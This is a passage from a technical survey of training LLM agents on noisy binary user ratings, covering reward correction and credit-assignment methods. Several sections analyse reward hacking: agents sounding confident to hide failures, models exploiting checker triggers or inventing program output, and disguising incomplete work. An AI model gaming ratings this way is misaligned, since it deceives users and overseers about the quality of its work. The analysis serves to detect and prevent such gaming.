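$$r_\theta(\tau)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}.$$

An S-shaped curve turns this into a value. In the form given by *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026), which adapts the method to code,

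$$v=\begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma\bigl(\beta(r_\theta-z)\bigr) & \text{after a thumbs-up},\\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\bigl(\beta(z-r_\theta)\bigr) & \text{after a thumbs-down},\end{cases}$$

and training minimizes the average of $\lambda_D-v$ or $\lambda_U-v$. The reference point $z$ measures how far the policy has moved from the frozen copy overall, and $\beta$ sets how quickly the curve flattens. The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ compensate for very unequal numbers of good and bad examples, as *SLIME* (2026) points out. If 86% of ratings are thumbs-up, as in the ChatGPT sample, a thumbs-down needs about six times the weight of a thumbs-up for the two groups to count equally.

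The curve is steepest where $r_\theta=z$, so episodes far from the reference point have little influence. If a rejected episode stays very likely despite training, KTO largely stops learning from it. This helps if the user pressed the wrong button but does harm if the rating was correct. *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (2024) describes KTO as resilient to noise in the data.

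Long episodes reach the flat part of the curve sooner because $r_\theta$ adds up over all steps. With $\beta=0.1$ and $z=0$, an approved 400-step episode loses more than half of its influence once each action becomes 5% more likely, and more than 90% once each becomes 10% more likely. In practice $z$ would also rise and reduce this effect, but a developer would probably still need a smaller $\beta$ for long tasks.

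In Ethayarajh and colleagues' experiments, KTO matched or outperformed methods that use pairs, though they caution that no single loss function suits every setting. BCO, a later method, changes the reference point. According to *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026), KTO averages the implicit rewards of other answers in the same batch and replaces a negative average with zero. BCO averages over both approved and rejected examples, which reduces bias and makes training more stable.

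KTO suits a developer who has old rated episodes but cannot run the tasks again. It doesn't require a reward model or new attempts, but the agent can learn only from what earlier versions did.

### When users err at constant rates

Suppose users give a thumbs-down to good work with probability $a$ and a thumbs-up to bad work with probability $b$, however the agent behaved. If a way of working succeeds with probability $g$, its share of thumbs-up is

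$$P(y=1)=g(1-a)+(1-g)\,b=b+(1-a-b)\,g.$$

If two ways of working have success rates $g_1$ and $g_2$, their shares of thumbs-up differ by $(1-a-b)(g_1-g_2)$. The errors shrink every difference by the same factor but preserve the order as long as $a+b<1$. In the earlier example, users rejected 5% of good work and missed 47.5% of failures, so the factor is 0.475, and a real improvement of five points raises the share of thumbs-up by only 2.4 points. If $a+b=1$, the ratings carry no information, and if $a+b$ exceeds 1, a thumbs-up is evidence of bad work.

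A developer who knows both rates can reverse the shrinkage by using the corrected reward

$$\hat R=\frac{y-b}{1-a-b}.$$

Good work gets a thumbs-up with probability $1-a$, so its average corrected reward is $(1-a-b)/(1-a-b)=1$. For bad work the average is $(b-b)/(1-a-b)=0$. The corrected reward is therefore right on average, but it is noisier than the raw ratings. In the example, a thumbs-up counts as 1.11 and a thumbs-down as −1, which makes the variance 4.4 times as large. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, apply this correction to language models. They credit Natarajan and colleagues (2013) with the same idea for ordinary supervised learning, and Wang, Liu and Li with applying it to rewards in reinforcement learning.

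If $a$ and $b$ are the same for all episodes, this correction has little effect. The baseline already removes the subtracted $b$, and dividing by a constant has the same effect as raising the learning rate. Cai and colleagues note that the version of GRPO that divides by each group's standard deviation cancels the correction.

The correction is more useful when error rates differ between kinds of tasks. Suppose users give a thumbs-down to 5% of successes on every kind of task, but a thumbs-up to 10% of failures on web pages and 60% on migrations. Raising the true success rate by five points then raises the share of thumbs-up by about 4.3 points on web pages and 1.8 on migrations. If the two kinds of task are equally common, training on raw ratings would favour a change that gains one success on web pages and loses two on migrations. The correction prevents this by giving every success the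 same weight.

When training a reward model, the developer can avoid dividing by a small number by letting $\sigma(u)$ be the probability that the work is good and fitting $b+(1-a-b)\,\sigma(u)$ to the ratings. The loss is still cross-entropy, but training no longer treats every thumbs-up as proof of success.

Cai and colleagues also propose a *forward correction* that needs only $a$. It gives a thumbs-up the weight $a$ and a thumbs-down the weight $-(1-a)$. This is the same as using the uncorrected rating $y$ with a baseline of $1-a$, since both weights equal $y-(1-a)$. So if error rates are constant, the update points in the right direction for the same reason as with any other baseline.

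Even so, the forward correction made a large difference in one of their experiments. The simulated checker rejected 45% of correct mathematical answers in some formats and 5% in others, and accepted 20% of wrong ones. Training on these rewards lowered a small Qwen model's average score from 20.3% to 17.6%, while adding the correction raised it to 31.9%. Some of this gain may have occurred because the corrected weights also bypass GRPO's normalization. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) tested the forward correction on data with 50% realistic wrong labels and found it no better than plain GRPO.

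### Estimating the error rates from an audit

A developer can estimate $a$ and $b$ by having experts audit a random sample of rated episodes, giving them the full trace and enough time to test the result. Suppose 1,000 rated episodes include 855 thumbs-up and 145 thumbs-down. The experts check 100 of each and find that 11 of the thumbs-up episodes are bad and 28 of the thumbs-down episodes are good.

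The developer first has to scale these numbers up to all 1,000 episodes. That gives about 94 bad and 761 good episodes among the thumbs-up, and about 104 bad and 41 good ones among the thumbs-down. The estimates are then $a=41/(761+41)$, or 5%, and $b=94/(94+104)$, or 47%. Calculating them directly from the 200 audited episodes would give 24% and 13%, because the audit covered most of the thumbs-down but only a small part of the thumbs-up.

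The estimate of $b$ is still rough. Eleven bad episodes in a hundred are compatible with a $b$ anywhere from about 30% to 60%, so $1-a-b$ could be anywhere from 0.35 to 0.65. The developer should therefore spend most of the audit on approved episodes. Experts can also miss the same faults as users, in which case the true $b$ is higher than the estimate. For example, an audit that did not compare record counts would have marked the migration's thumbs-up as correct.

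Cai and colleagues estimate $a$ with less work by having a second model recheck some of the rejected answers and assuming that all accepted answers are right. In the example, this would give 4.6%, close to the true 5%. But it gives no information about $b$, which is usually the larger problem in long tasks.

An estimate of this kind can be good enough to help. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, cites one that estimated reward models' error rates from a labelled sample and gained up to 6.7 points on mathematics by correcting for them.

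### When errors depend on the agent's behaviour

Suppose an agent can do a job in two ways. Method A succeeds 80% of the time and reports problems openly, so users notice 90% of its failures. Method B succeeds 70% of the time and always reports confidently, so users notice only 20% of its failures. If users give a thumbs-down only to the failures they notice, A gets a thumbs-up 82% of the time ($0.8+0.2\times0.1$) and B gets one 94% of the time ($0.7+0.3\times0.8$).

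| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 80% | 70% |
| Failures that users approve | 10% | 80% |
| Thumbs-up | 82% | 94% |
| Estimated success, using the average error rate | 62.5% | 87.5% |
| Estimated success, using each method's own error rate | 80% | 70% |

Collecting more ratings makes the developer more likely to choose the wrong method, B. With 20 ratings for each method, the developer still has about a 12% chance of picking A. With 200 ratings each, that chance is below one in a thousand. About 110 ratings each are enough to make B look better by the usual statistical standard.

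The ratings are misleading because they measure only the failures that users notice, which are 18% of all episodes for A and 6% for B. Hiding half of the failures lowers this percentage as much as halving the failure rate does, and is often easier. B gets the better ratings unless users notice at least 60% of its failures.

Correcting all ratings with the average error rate makes the comparison less accurate. If the developer uses both methods equally often, an audit will show that users approve 52% of failures overall, and correcting with that figure widens B's apparent lead from 12 points to 25. Using a separate error rate for each method gives the right answer, but only if the audit is accurate. If it estimated B's error rate at 70% instead of 80%, the two methods would appear equally good. Even with accurate rates, the developer needs about 1,250 ratings per method to confirm that A is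 better.

The methods don't come with labels in training. The agent's reports can become slightly more confident with each update, so an error rate measured last month may no longer apply. The audit has to use recent episodes and include features of the agent's behaviour, such as whether it ran checks and how confident its report sounds. If users miss more failures after confident reports, the developer can at least see that the ratings favour such reports.

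### Experiments with wrong rewards

Most of the evidence on how much error training tolerates comes from experiments on mathematics and programming, in which researchers add errors to an otherwise reliable checker. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analysed GRPO mathematically and found that, when errors are random, the sign of $1-a-b$ determines the direction of learning. They then trained Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems, flipping the test results at different rates. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the validation problems on its first attempt.

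| Correct programs rejected ($a$) | Wrong programs accepted ($b$) | $1-a-b$ | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 10% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The third and fourth rows have the same factor, but wrongly accepting bad programs did more damage than wrongly rejecting good ones. Users rating long tasks are more likely to make the more damaging error, missing a failure, than to reject good work.

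In theory, training with random errors reaches the same final performance as training without them, only more slowly. Rad and colleagues stopped after two passes through the data, so they could not test this. The prediction no longer holds if the developer penalizes the policy for moving away from its starting point, as is common. The errors weaken the reward but not the penalty, so training settles at a lower level of performance, and longer training does not make up the difference.

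Other experiments found even greater tolerance, though it varied widely between models. In one that Gupta and Joshi describe, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72% on a mathematics benchmark after training with the rewards for 40% of the questions flipped, compared with 76% after training without errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were flipped. The distribution of errors also matters. In another study they review, flipping all the rewards in up to 15% of the groups of attempts lowered scores by less than two points, while flipping the rewards of 10% of individual attempts lowered them by three to five. Users' errors are more like the individual flips, since each user rates a different episode.

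Some of the most striking results on wrong labels do not carry over to thumbs. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports good results with wrong reference answers for 60% of the problems, though with 90% the model did worse than one trained on a single correct example. When the reference answer is wrong, the checker rejects correct solutions, but it also rejects nearly all incorrect ones, because they rarely match the wrong reference. So with 60% wrong answers, $a$ is about 60%, $b$ is close to zero, and the factor $1-a-b$ is still about 0.4. If users flipped 60% of their thumbs, $a$ and $b$ would both be 60%, the factor would be −0.2, and the agent would get worse.

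Wrong labels are a harder test when they match the model's own common mistakes, because the checker then rewards those mistakes. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) tested such labels and found little damage in most settings when up to 30% of the labels were wrong. Above 30%, the result depended on the model and the subject. Qwen tolerated 70% wrong labels in mathematics and science but got worse on graph problems when 50% were wrong.

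The choice of model may also make these results look better than they are. Gupta and Joshi found that 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model. In one of them, completely random rewards improved a Qwen model by 21 points on a mathematics benchmark, almost as much as correct rewards, but did little for other model families or made them worse. Researchers disagree about why, and some suspect that Qwen had seen the benchmark before. Good results with a noisy reward therefore don't prove that the model learned from the reward.

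*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) is the closest parallel to methods A and B. It trained two small models, Qwen and OLMo, on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which they initially got right about 20% of the time. Random errors in the labels mostly delayed learning, as did a checker that rejected every answer written in English. Qwen switched to Chinese and OLMo learned to get past the language detector by repeating English words, but both went on to learn arithmetic.

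Wrongly accepted answers did much more harm when they followed a pattern. One checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly". The model learned to begin with that word and still calculated mostly correctly, but Gupta and Joshi report that its accuracy stopped improving at 64%, compared with 86% under a correct checker. When the accepted word was "python", the model learned to write something resembling a Python program and invent its output, and accuracy fell to 0.6%.

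Egashira and colleagues attribute the difference to two properties of the rewarded pattern: how often the model produces it before training, and whether answers that contain it are better or worse than average. If the pattern is common, progress stalls when it goes with better answers, and performance collapses when it goes with worse ones. Rare patterns that go with worse answers tend to disappear before they do harm. The checker's overall error rate is a poor guide to how training will turn out. In one experiment, a checker accepted wrong answers that were slightly too high or slightly too low. When it accepted them on only one side, it made fewer errors but the models ended up worse, probably because they learned to guess consistently too high or too low.

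A confident closing report could act as such a trigger for a user who reads nothing else. If the agent is usually confident when its work is good, rewarding confidence would do little harm at first, but improvement would stall once every report sounded confident. If the agent tends to sound confident when it has skipped the tests, rewarding confidence would make the work worse. Agents already write confident reports often at the start of training.

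Mixing in correct labels helps, but how many are needed depends on the kind of damage. Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty checker with a correct one at regular intervals. Where progress had stalled, using the correct checker in one of every ten training steps largely restored it. Preventing collapse required the correct checker in every second step, and even then the model usually kept producing the trigger. A developer who relies on expert audits might be able to audit one step in ten, but could hardly audit every second step when each episode lasts two days.

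Gupta and Joshi found no study that trained agents on long tasks with imperfect checks of this kind. The tolerance of random errors may well carry over to long tasks, since it follows from simple mathematics, but the percentages come from problems that a model solves in one answer.

### Lenient users and easy tasks

A reward model can represent the differences between lenient and harsh users, and between types of task, as offsets:

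$$P(y=1)=\sigma\bigl(u(x,\tau)+\alpha_{\text{user}}+\gamma_{\text{type}}\bigr).$$

A lenient user has a high $\alpha$, and a type of task that users usually approve has a high $\gamma$. Only $u$ should count as reward.

If the rating itself is the reward, the developer can put the offsets into the baseline. Suppose half of the ratings come from lenient users, who approve 95% of episodes, and half from harsh users, who approve 50% of equally good work. With a shared baseline of 0.725, every thumbs-up has an advantage of 0.275. With separate baselines, a thumbs-up has an advantage of 0.05 from a lenient user and 0.5 from a harsh one. This reduces the variance of the advantage by about a quarter. The average update stays the same as long as the baselines depend only on what the developer knew before the agent started.

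Most users rate too few episodes for a reliable personal baseline, so the developer should pull each user's average towards the overall share $m$:

$$m_{\text{user}}=\frac{n\bar y+k\,m}{n+k},$$

where $n$ is the number of the user's other ratings, $\bar y$ is their average, and $k$ sets how strongly the overall share counts. If a user approved all four of their other episodes, $m=0.8$ and $k=10$, the baseline is 0.86. The rating that the developer is about to use must stay out of the average, or it would partly cancel itself.

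The offsets matter more for reward models, which can otherwise learn the type of task instead of the quality of the work. In the earlier example of bug fixes (90% approved) and migrations (60% approved), the task type alone provides 0.09 bits of information about each rating. That is nearly as much as the 0.10 bits that a rating provided about quality in the earlier example with 20% flips, and the type is much easier to learn because it usually appears in the first line of the request.

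A model that learned only this would do no harm if it rated every migration alike, but it may have learned features that distinguish bug fixes from migrations, such as few changed files and a short report. The agent can then raise its reward on a migration by making it look like a bug fix, for example by moving one table and reporting that the job is finished.

To detect the shortcut, the developer can train a second model to predict ratings from the request alone. If it does almost as well as the full reward model, the full model has learned little about quality. The developer can also measure how often the reward model ranks an approved episode above a rejected one of the same type. A model that relies only on the type will be right half the time.

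The offsets remove most of the shortcut, provided the developer defines the types from the request alone. If "episodes with short reports" were a type, the correction would also remove the effect of the agent's choice to write a short report. The developer can also balance the data. Nie and colleagues filtered their pairs of chat replies by differences in length and number of emojis so that their preference model would not rely on these superficial features. KTO needs similar care because it compares all episodes in a batch with a shared reference point and would otherwise reinforce almost everything the agent did for lenient users.

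Offsets can hide real failures, because the ratings alone don't show whether a user is harsh or the agent serves that user badly. If the agent regularly fails at companies with old, poorly documented databases, the model will mistake their users' low ratings for harshness and correct for it. Only an audit of episodes from these companies and from others can show whether these users judge more strictly or get worse work.

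## Dividing one rating among the steps of an episode

Even after a developer corrects for users' mistakes and leniency, a rating is one number for an episode of hundreds of steps. *Credit assignment* means deciding how much praise or blame each step deserves for that rating.

The plain policy gradient and GRPO both give every step the advantage of the whole episode instead of dividing the rating among the steps. A thumbs-down for the data migration would therefore make the agent less likely to skip malformed records, but also less likely to back up the database, read the old pipeline's documentation and run the tests, all of which it did well.

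Over many episodes, these errors cancel. If the agent skips records in 20% of migrations, users always notice, and nothing else goes wrong, the baseline is 0.8. Backing up the database gets 0.2 in 80% of migrations and −0.8 in the rest, which averages zero. Skipping records gets −0.8 every time. Uniform credit is therefore right on average, but the other 399 steps add noise to every update, so longer episodes need more ratings. Zhang describes a project called RAGEN in which agents trained with uniform credit fell into an "echo trap", repeatedly calling the same tool with the same parameters, because the signal was too noisy to separate useful actions from redundant ones.

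An older method discounts the reward by a factor $\gamma$ for every step between the action and the end, so step $t$ of $T$ receives $\gamma^{T-t}R$. With $\gamma=0.99$, the first of 400 steps receives 1.8% of the reward and step 120 receives 6%, while the closing report receives all of it. The last 68 steps get half of the total credit. This makes the problem worse in the migration, because the user read only the report. With $\gamma=0.999$, the first step still gets 67%, which is close to uniform credit. A discount depends only on where a step comes in the episode, not on what the agent did there. Its proper use is to make the agent finish sooner, and several of the methods below keep it for that purpose.

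### Credit as a change in prediction

A better way to divide a rating is to have a critic predict, after each step, the probability that the episode will end in a thumbs-up. The credit for step $t$ is the change in that prediction:

$$c_t=p_t-p_{t-1}.$$

In a four-step episode, the critic might predict a 0.70 probability of a thumbs-up from the request alone, then 0.75, 0.30 and 0.35 after the first three steps. After the fourth, the user presses thumbs-down, which counts as 0. Each step's credit is the change from the previous prediction, so the credits are +0.05, −0.45, +0.05 and −0.35. They add up to −0.70, the rating minus the first prediction, because the predictions in between cancel out. The first prediction acts as a baseline, so this method divides the episode's advantage among the four steps instead of assigning all of it to each.

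The prediction $p_t$ estimates the value function $V$. If the predictions are exact, an action's credit, averaged over the environment's possible responses, equals the advantage $Q-V$.

Exact predictions would also stop the total variance of the credit from growing with the length of the episode. Each change in the prediction averages zero given everything before it, so the changes are uncorrelated and their variances add up to the variance of the rating. For a rating that is a thumbs-up 80% of the time, this is $0.8\times0.2=0.16$ for the whole episode. Under uniform credit, each of the 400 steps has a variance of 0.16, for a total of 64. If the size of a step's credit is unrelated to the size of its gradient, the noise in the update falls by the same factor of 400.

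Real critics do worse, but even a mediocre one can help. If each prediction is off by a random error of about five percentage points, the errors add $2\times0.05^2$ to the variance of each credit, or 2 over the whole episode. The total variance is then about 2.2, which is about thirteen times the ideal but only a thirtieth of the variance under uniform credit. Training the critic is the bigger difficulty, because a critic that can predict that skipping records leads to a thumbs-down has already learned most of what the agent was supposed to learn from the ratings.

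Researchers call this approach return decomposition. The best-known early method is RUDDER, from 2019. As Zhang describes it, RUDDER trains a sequence model to predict the final reward from an unfinished episode and credits each step with the change in the prediction. SPA-RL, a version for language-model agents, uses a small network that estimates progress on a scale from 0 to 1, and its final estimate has to match the reward. The network adds almost no computation to training. IGPO credits each step with the change in the logarithm of the predicted probability of success, so a fall from 2% to 1% counts as much as a fall from 80% to 40%.

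AgentPRM trains its critic by *temporal-difference learning*, which moves each prediction towards the next one:

$$V(s_t)\leftarrow V(s_t)+\alpha\bigl[r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)\bigr].$$

Here $r_t$ is any reward that arrives at step $t$, usually zero until the end, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. The alternative is to run the agent several times from each intermediate step and count the successes, but this means restarting servers and repeating real tool calls. According to Zhang, AgentPRM needed an eighth as many samples as critics trained on such counts, on tasks in tool use, programming and web navigation. AgentPRM's reported gain over a model that scores only outcomes is 19%.

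A learned critic can also make training less effective. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists published results for PPO (proximal policy optimization), an older algorithm that trains a critic alongside the policy. On ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters succeeded 80.4% of the time after training with PPO and 77.6% after GRPO. With the 1.5-billion-parameter version, the success rate was 54.4% after PPO and 72.8% after GRPO.

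### When the prediction falls too late

A perfect critic would lower its prediction at step 120, when the agent writes the line that skips malformed records. A real critic may overlook that line and lower its prediction only when the missing records become apparent, for example when the agent counts the records at step 300. The counting step then gets the blame for the error made at step 120.

With exact predictions, checks would not have this problem. Some would raise the prediction and others would lower it, and the changes would average to zero, apart from any gain from letting the agent repair the damage. But a critic that overlooks faults is too optimistic before the check, so its prediction falls on average. Suppose it always predicts 0.80 before the agent counts the records. In a quarter of migrations the count reveals a loss and the prediction falls to 0.30, and in the rest it rises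 to 0.85. The average credit for counting is then about −0.09, so the agent learns to stop doing it.

Zhang makes a related distinction between bad decisions, missing information and sensible exploratory actions that turned out badly. He finds that most current methods judge actions by their results and do not separate these cases.

One partial remedy is to pass some of each later change back to the steps before it:

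$$\hat A_t=c_t+\lambda c_{t+1}+\lambda^2c_{t+2}+\dots$$

This is generalized advantage estimation (GAE) without a discount. AgentPRM also uses GAE. With $\lambda=0$, each step is credited only with its own change. With $\lambda=1$, each step is credited with the final rating minus the prediction before that step, so the critic is only a baseline. The credits for the four-step episode are as follows.

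| Step | Uniform credit | $\lambda=0$ | $\lambda=0.5$ | $\lambda=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.70 | +0.05 | −0.21 | −0.70 |
| 2 | −0.70 | −0.45 | −0.51 | −0.75 |
| 3 | −0.70 | +0.05 | −0.13 | −0.30 |
| 4 | −0.70 | −0.35 | −0.35 | −0.35 |

A high $\lambda$ helps when the critic's estimate drops only long after a fault, but it brings back much of the noise. In a long episode, $\lambda$ must be very close to 1 to help. With $\lambda=0.95$, the critic's prediction error at step 400 counts toward the credit for step 120 with a weight of less than one in a million.

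Another remedy is to give the critic information that the agent did not have. During training, SWEET-RL, as Zhang describes it, gives its critic the correct answer and the rest of the episode, while the agent still sees only what it would see in use. For the migration, the critic could be given the company's report from nine days later that the monthly totals were too low. It could then search the 400 steps for the cause and find a line that showed no sign of a problem when the agent wrote it.

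### Comparing attempts that reached the same state

Some methods avoid training a critic by comparing what the agent did when it faced the same situation more than once. GiGPO (group-in-group policy optimization) has the agent attempt the same task several times, as GRPO does, then finds steps where the agent saw exactly the same observation and compares the discounted rewards that followed.

Suppose four attempts at a household chore reach the same view of a kitchen. In two of them the agent opens the fridge and succeeds 5 and 10 steps later. In the other two it walks to the sofa and fails. With a discount of 0.99 per step, the rewards are 0.95, 0.90, 0 and 0, and their mean is 0.46. Subtracting the mean gives +0.49 and +0.44 for opening the fridge and −0.46 for each walk to the sofa. GiGPO usually divides these differences by their standard deviation, then adds them, with a fixed weight,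 to the episode's ordinary GRPO advantage.

The comparison works well in small simulated worlds. On ALFWorld, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model succeeded 90.8% of the time when trained with GiGPO and 77.6% with GRPO. On WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent has to buy a product that fits a description, GRPO reached 66.1%. Two later papers give different figures for GiGPO on WebShop, 72.8% and 75.2%, perhaps because they took them from different variants of the method.

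However, identical observations can follow different histories. Two agents may see the same kitchen when only one of them is already holding the object it was sent to fetch. Identical situations are also rare in software work, because after a hundred edits hardly any two attempts have left the files in the same state. A step without a match can be compared only with the other steps in the group.

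### Looking back from a success

Hindsight methods start from the outcome and ask how much more likely an action becomes once one knows that the episode succeeded. Suppose that an agent faced with malformed records logs them in 25% of attempts and skips them in the other 75%. Logging leads to success 90% of the time and skipping 30% of the time, so the overall success rate is 45%. Half of the successes come from attempts with logging ($0.25\times0.9=0.225$). Knowing that an attempt succeeded therefore raises the probability that the agent logged the records from 25% to 50%, a ratio of 2. In general, by Bayes' rule,

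$$\rho=\frac{P(a\mid s,\text{success})}{\pi(a\mid s)}=\frac{P(\text{success}\mid s,a)}{P(\text{success}\mid s)}.$$

The ratio for skipping is 0.3/0.45, or two thirds. An action with a ratio above 1 made success more likely, and one with a ratio below 1 made it less likely.

Tan and colleagues' method, HCAPO, estimates such a ratio with the agent's own language model. They insert the successful final state into the prompt and measure the probability the model assigns to each action the agent took. They divide this score by the average score of all the steps in the episode, limit extreme values, and multiply the result by the discounted reward. They then rescale the product across the group of attempts and add it to the GRPO advantage. HCAPO scores only the recorded actions, although Zhang summarizes it as imagining alternative continuations. Scoring existing text takes one pass through the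 model, so the method needs little compute, and it accounted for 8.3% of training time.

With the 7-billion-parameter model, HCAPO reached 91.4% on ALFWorld and 73.8% on WebShop. It beat GRPO by 13.8 and 7.7 points, but its 0.6-point lead over GiGPO on ALFWorld is smaller than the variation between training runs. It also shortened the agent's WebShop episodes from about 7.8 steps to 5.8.

HCAPO's estimate departs from the theory in a way that could matter for long tasks. The formula divides an action's probability with hindsight by its probability without hindsight, whereas HCAPO divides by the average for other actions. If the agent would save a file 99% of the time anyway, and knowing the outcome doesn't change that, the true ratio is about 1. But saving the file has a higher probability with hindsight than a difficult decision does, so HCAPO gives the routine step more credit.

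Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *GraphHCA*, remove the need for the language model's opinion. If an action always leads to the same next state, the chance of success after the action is simply the chance of success from that next state. The hindsight ratio is then $\Phi(s')/\Phi(s)$, where $\Phi$ is the probability of success, and its logarithm is

$$\log\rho=\log\Phi(s')-\log\Phi(s).$$

Credit from hindsight and credit from a change in prediction therefore turn out to be the same thing on different scales.

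To estimate $\Phi$, GraphHCA merges all attempts at a task into one graph. Each distinct state is a node, and each action is an arrow weighted by how often the agent took it. Successful endings have the value 1 and failed ones 0. Every other state's value is the weighted average of the values of the states that follow it, times a discount. Repeating this calculation always converges to a single set of values. In the example with malformed records, ignoring the discount, logging gets a credit of $\log 2$, or +0.69, and skipping gets −0.41. GraphHCA then compares these credits among actions taken from the same state.

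With this method, the early steps of a failed attempt still get positive credit if they led to a promising state from which other attempts succeeded. Zhu and colleagues report scores up to 24.6 points higher than GRPO on ALFWorld, and up to 4.7 points higher than the best earlier method with step-level credit. The derivation requires an environment that always responds to an action in the same way, which is true of a simulated kitchen but not of a company's live servers.

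### How far to trust the credit for a step

Credit for single steps is more specific than credit for the whole episode, but it rests on fewer comparisons. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes GACA, which mixes the two in a proportion that varies from step to step:

$$A_t=(1-\lambda_t)A^{\text{episode}}+\lambda_tA^{\text{step}}_t,\qquad \lambda_t=\min\{0.5+0.25\,c_t,\ 1\}.$$

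In this formula, $\lambda_t$ is a mixing weight and $c_t$ measures how surprising the agent's words at step $t$ were to the agent's own model, relative to the average step of the episode. A step of average surprise gets 75% of its credit from the comparison of steps, which GACA takes from GiGPO, and 25% from the episode. A step at least twice as surprising as average gets all its credit from the step comparison. The reasoning is that an agent writes surprising words when it has a real choice to make. In a test on 64 situations, the agent chose different actions on repeated tries 18% of the time where its words were more surprising and 10% of the time where they were less surprising.

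GACA's small model reached 96.9% on ALFWorld, compared with 72.8% in the published result for GRPO. Less than half of this difference seems to come from credit assignment, because the same model reached 85.9% in the researchers' control runs, which used the same training but with episode credit only.

| Credit used in training (1.5-billion-parameter model) | Success on ALFWorld |
|---|---|
| Episode only | 85.9% |
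| Step only | 84.6% |
| Fixed mixture, half and half | 93.1% |
| GACA's weights, shuffled among the steps | 88.5% |
| GACA | 96.9% |

Step credit alone did no better than episode credit, but an equal mixture of the two beat both by more than seven points, which may be the most useful result. The evidence that varying the weights helps is weaker, because the researchers trained only one model of each size and reported the version that scored best in validation. On WebShop, GACA reached 81.0% with the small model and 83.6% with the larger one.

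Surprise is also an unreliable sign of which steps matter. An agent that routinely skips malformed records writes that line with high confidence, so GACA would give the step less than the average weight. CARL, another method in Zhang's survey, updates the agent only at its most uncertain decisions. It reportedly matched full training with 72% fewer updates, but it would not correct a mistake that the agent made confidently.

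### Asking the agent which steps mattered

An agent on a long task has to summarize its history from time to time, because the full record becomes too long for the model to read at once. In *Self-Credit*, Yin, Yin and colleagues (2026) use these summaries to assign credit. They prompt the agent to cite the earlier steps that supplied the decisive evidence, and increase the weight of those steps in training.

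An agent could exploit this by citing everything, so the method compares citations across several attempts at the same question. A step cited in at least two successful attempts and no failed ones gets extra positive weight. A step cited in at least two failed attempts and no successful ones gets a larger penalty. A step cited in both successful and failed attempts gets no extra credit. Two searches count as the same step if they returned largely the same documents.

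Yin and colleagues tested the method on BrowseComp-Plus, where an agent answers difficult questions by searching a fixed collection of documents. Training raised the scores of their two Qwen models by about 37 percentage points, and the models beat the best competing training methods by 8.5 and 5.6 points. The test had 83 questions, so a lead of 8.5 points is about seven questions. On two other research benchmarks, the lead over the best competitor was just under five points. These tasks are closer in length to real agent work than household chores are, but each still has one correct answer.

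In the migration, the agent never mentioned step 120 again. It probably would not have cited the step as decisive, so a thumbs-down would have given that step no extra blame.

In *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) have the agent judge its progress before every action. A positive judgment adds 0.1 to the reward, a negative one subtracts 0.1, and a neutral one changes nothing. These judgments count only during the middle of training, after the agent has had some practice making them. Their weight returns to zero before the end so that the agent finishes by optimizing the real outcome.

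On WebShop, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 65.6% with GRPO, 76.6% when it also wrote the verdicts, and 80.5% when the verdicts counted as reward too. Most of the improvement therefore came from thinking before acting. The method also adds up the verdicts into one number for the episode, which GRPO applies to every step, so it doesn't divide the credit among the steps. Over 400 steps the verdicts could add up to 40, while the user's rating adds at most 1, so an agent could earn far more reward by approving its own steps than by satisfying the user. A developer would at least have to divide the sum by the number of steps.

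### Only one attempt at each task

None of these results involved a user's rating. The rewards came from automatic checks or, on BrowseComp-Plus, from a language model that compared the answer with the correct one. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* limited its episodes to 50 steps on ALFWorld and 15 on WebShop. Zhang says current tests run for 5 to 30 turns, and calls credit assignment with uncertain or subjective rewards "largely unsolved". He also found that none of the 41 main methods in his survey had a comparison that used equal amounts of computing, so it is unclear whether a developer could have gained as much by running more attempts and giving every step the same credit.

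The amount of feedback also differs. GACA's small model trained for 300 updates, each on 16 tasks with eight attempts per task, for a total of 38,400 scored attempts. If users rated 2% of episodes, it would take about 1.9 million episodes to collect that many ratings.

Most of the methods also depend on repeated attempts at the same task, but a company migrates its pipeline only once. With a single attempt, GraphHCA's graph is a straight line. Every step of a successful episode then brings the end closer by the same factor and gets the same credit, and there are no two actions taken from the same state to compare. GiGPO also has no such actions to compare unless the agent happens to return to an earlier state.

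HCAPO can still calculate its ratios, because it compares steps within one episode, and the developer could take the scale for them from other users' episodes. But it cannot divide a thumbs-down among the steps, because the reward is then zero, and multiplying it by any ratio still gives zero. It can't single out step 120 after a thumbs-up either, because Tan and colleagues remove negative hindsight credit from successful episodes as a precaution, so the step keeps its uniform share of the positive rating. Self-Credit falls back on the agent's unchecked citations after a thumbs-up, and after a thumbs-down it assigns equal blame to all steps, because its extra penalty requires at least two failed attempts.

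A trained critic is the main method that remains usable. It needs many rated episodes, but they can come from different tasks and users. The table shows the consequences for one rated migration, assuming a million-token trace.

| Method | What remains with one rated attempt | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform credit | Everything, with a baseline from other users' episodes | None |
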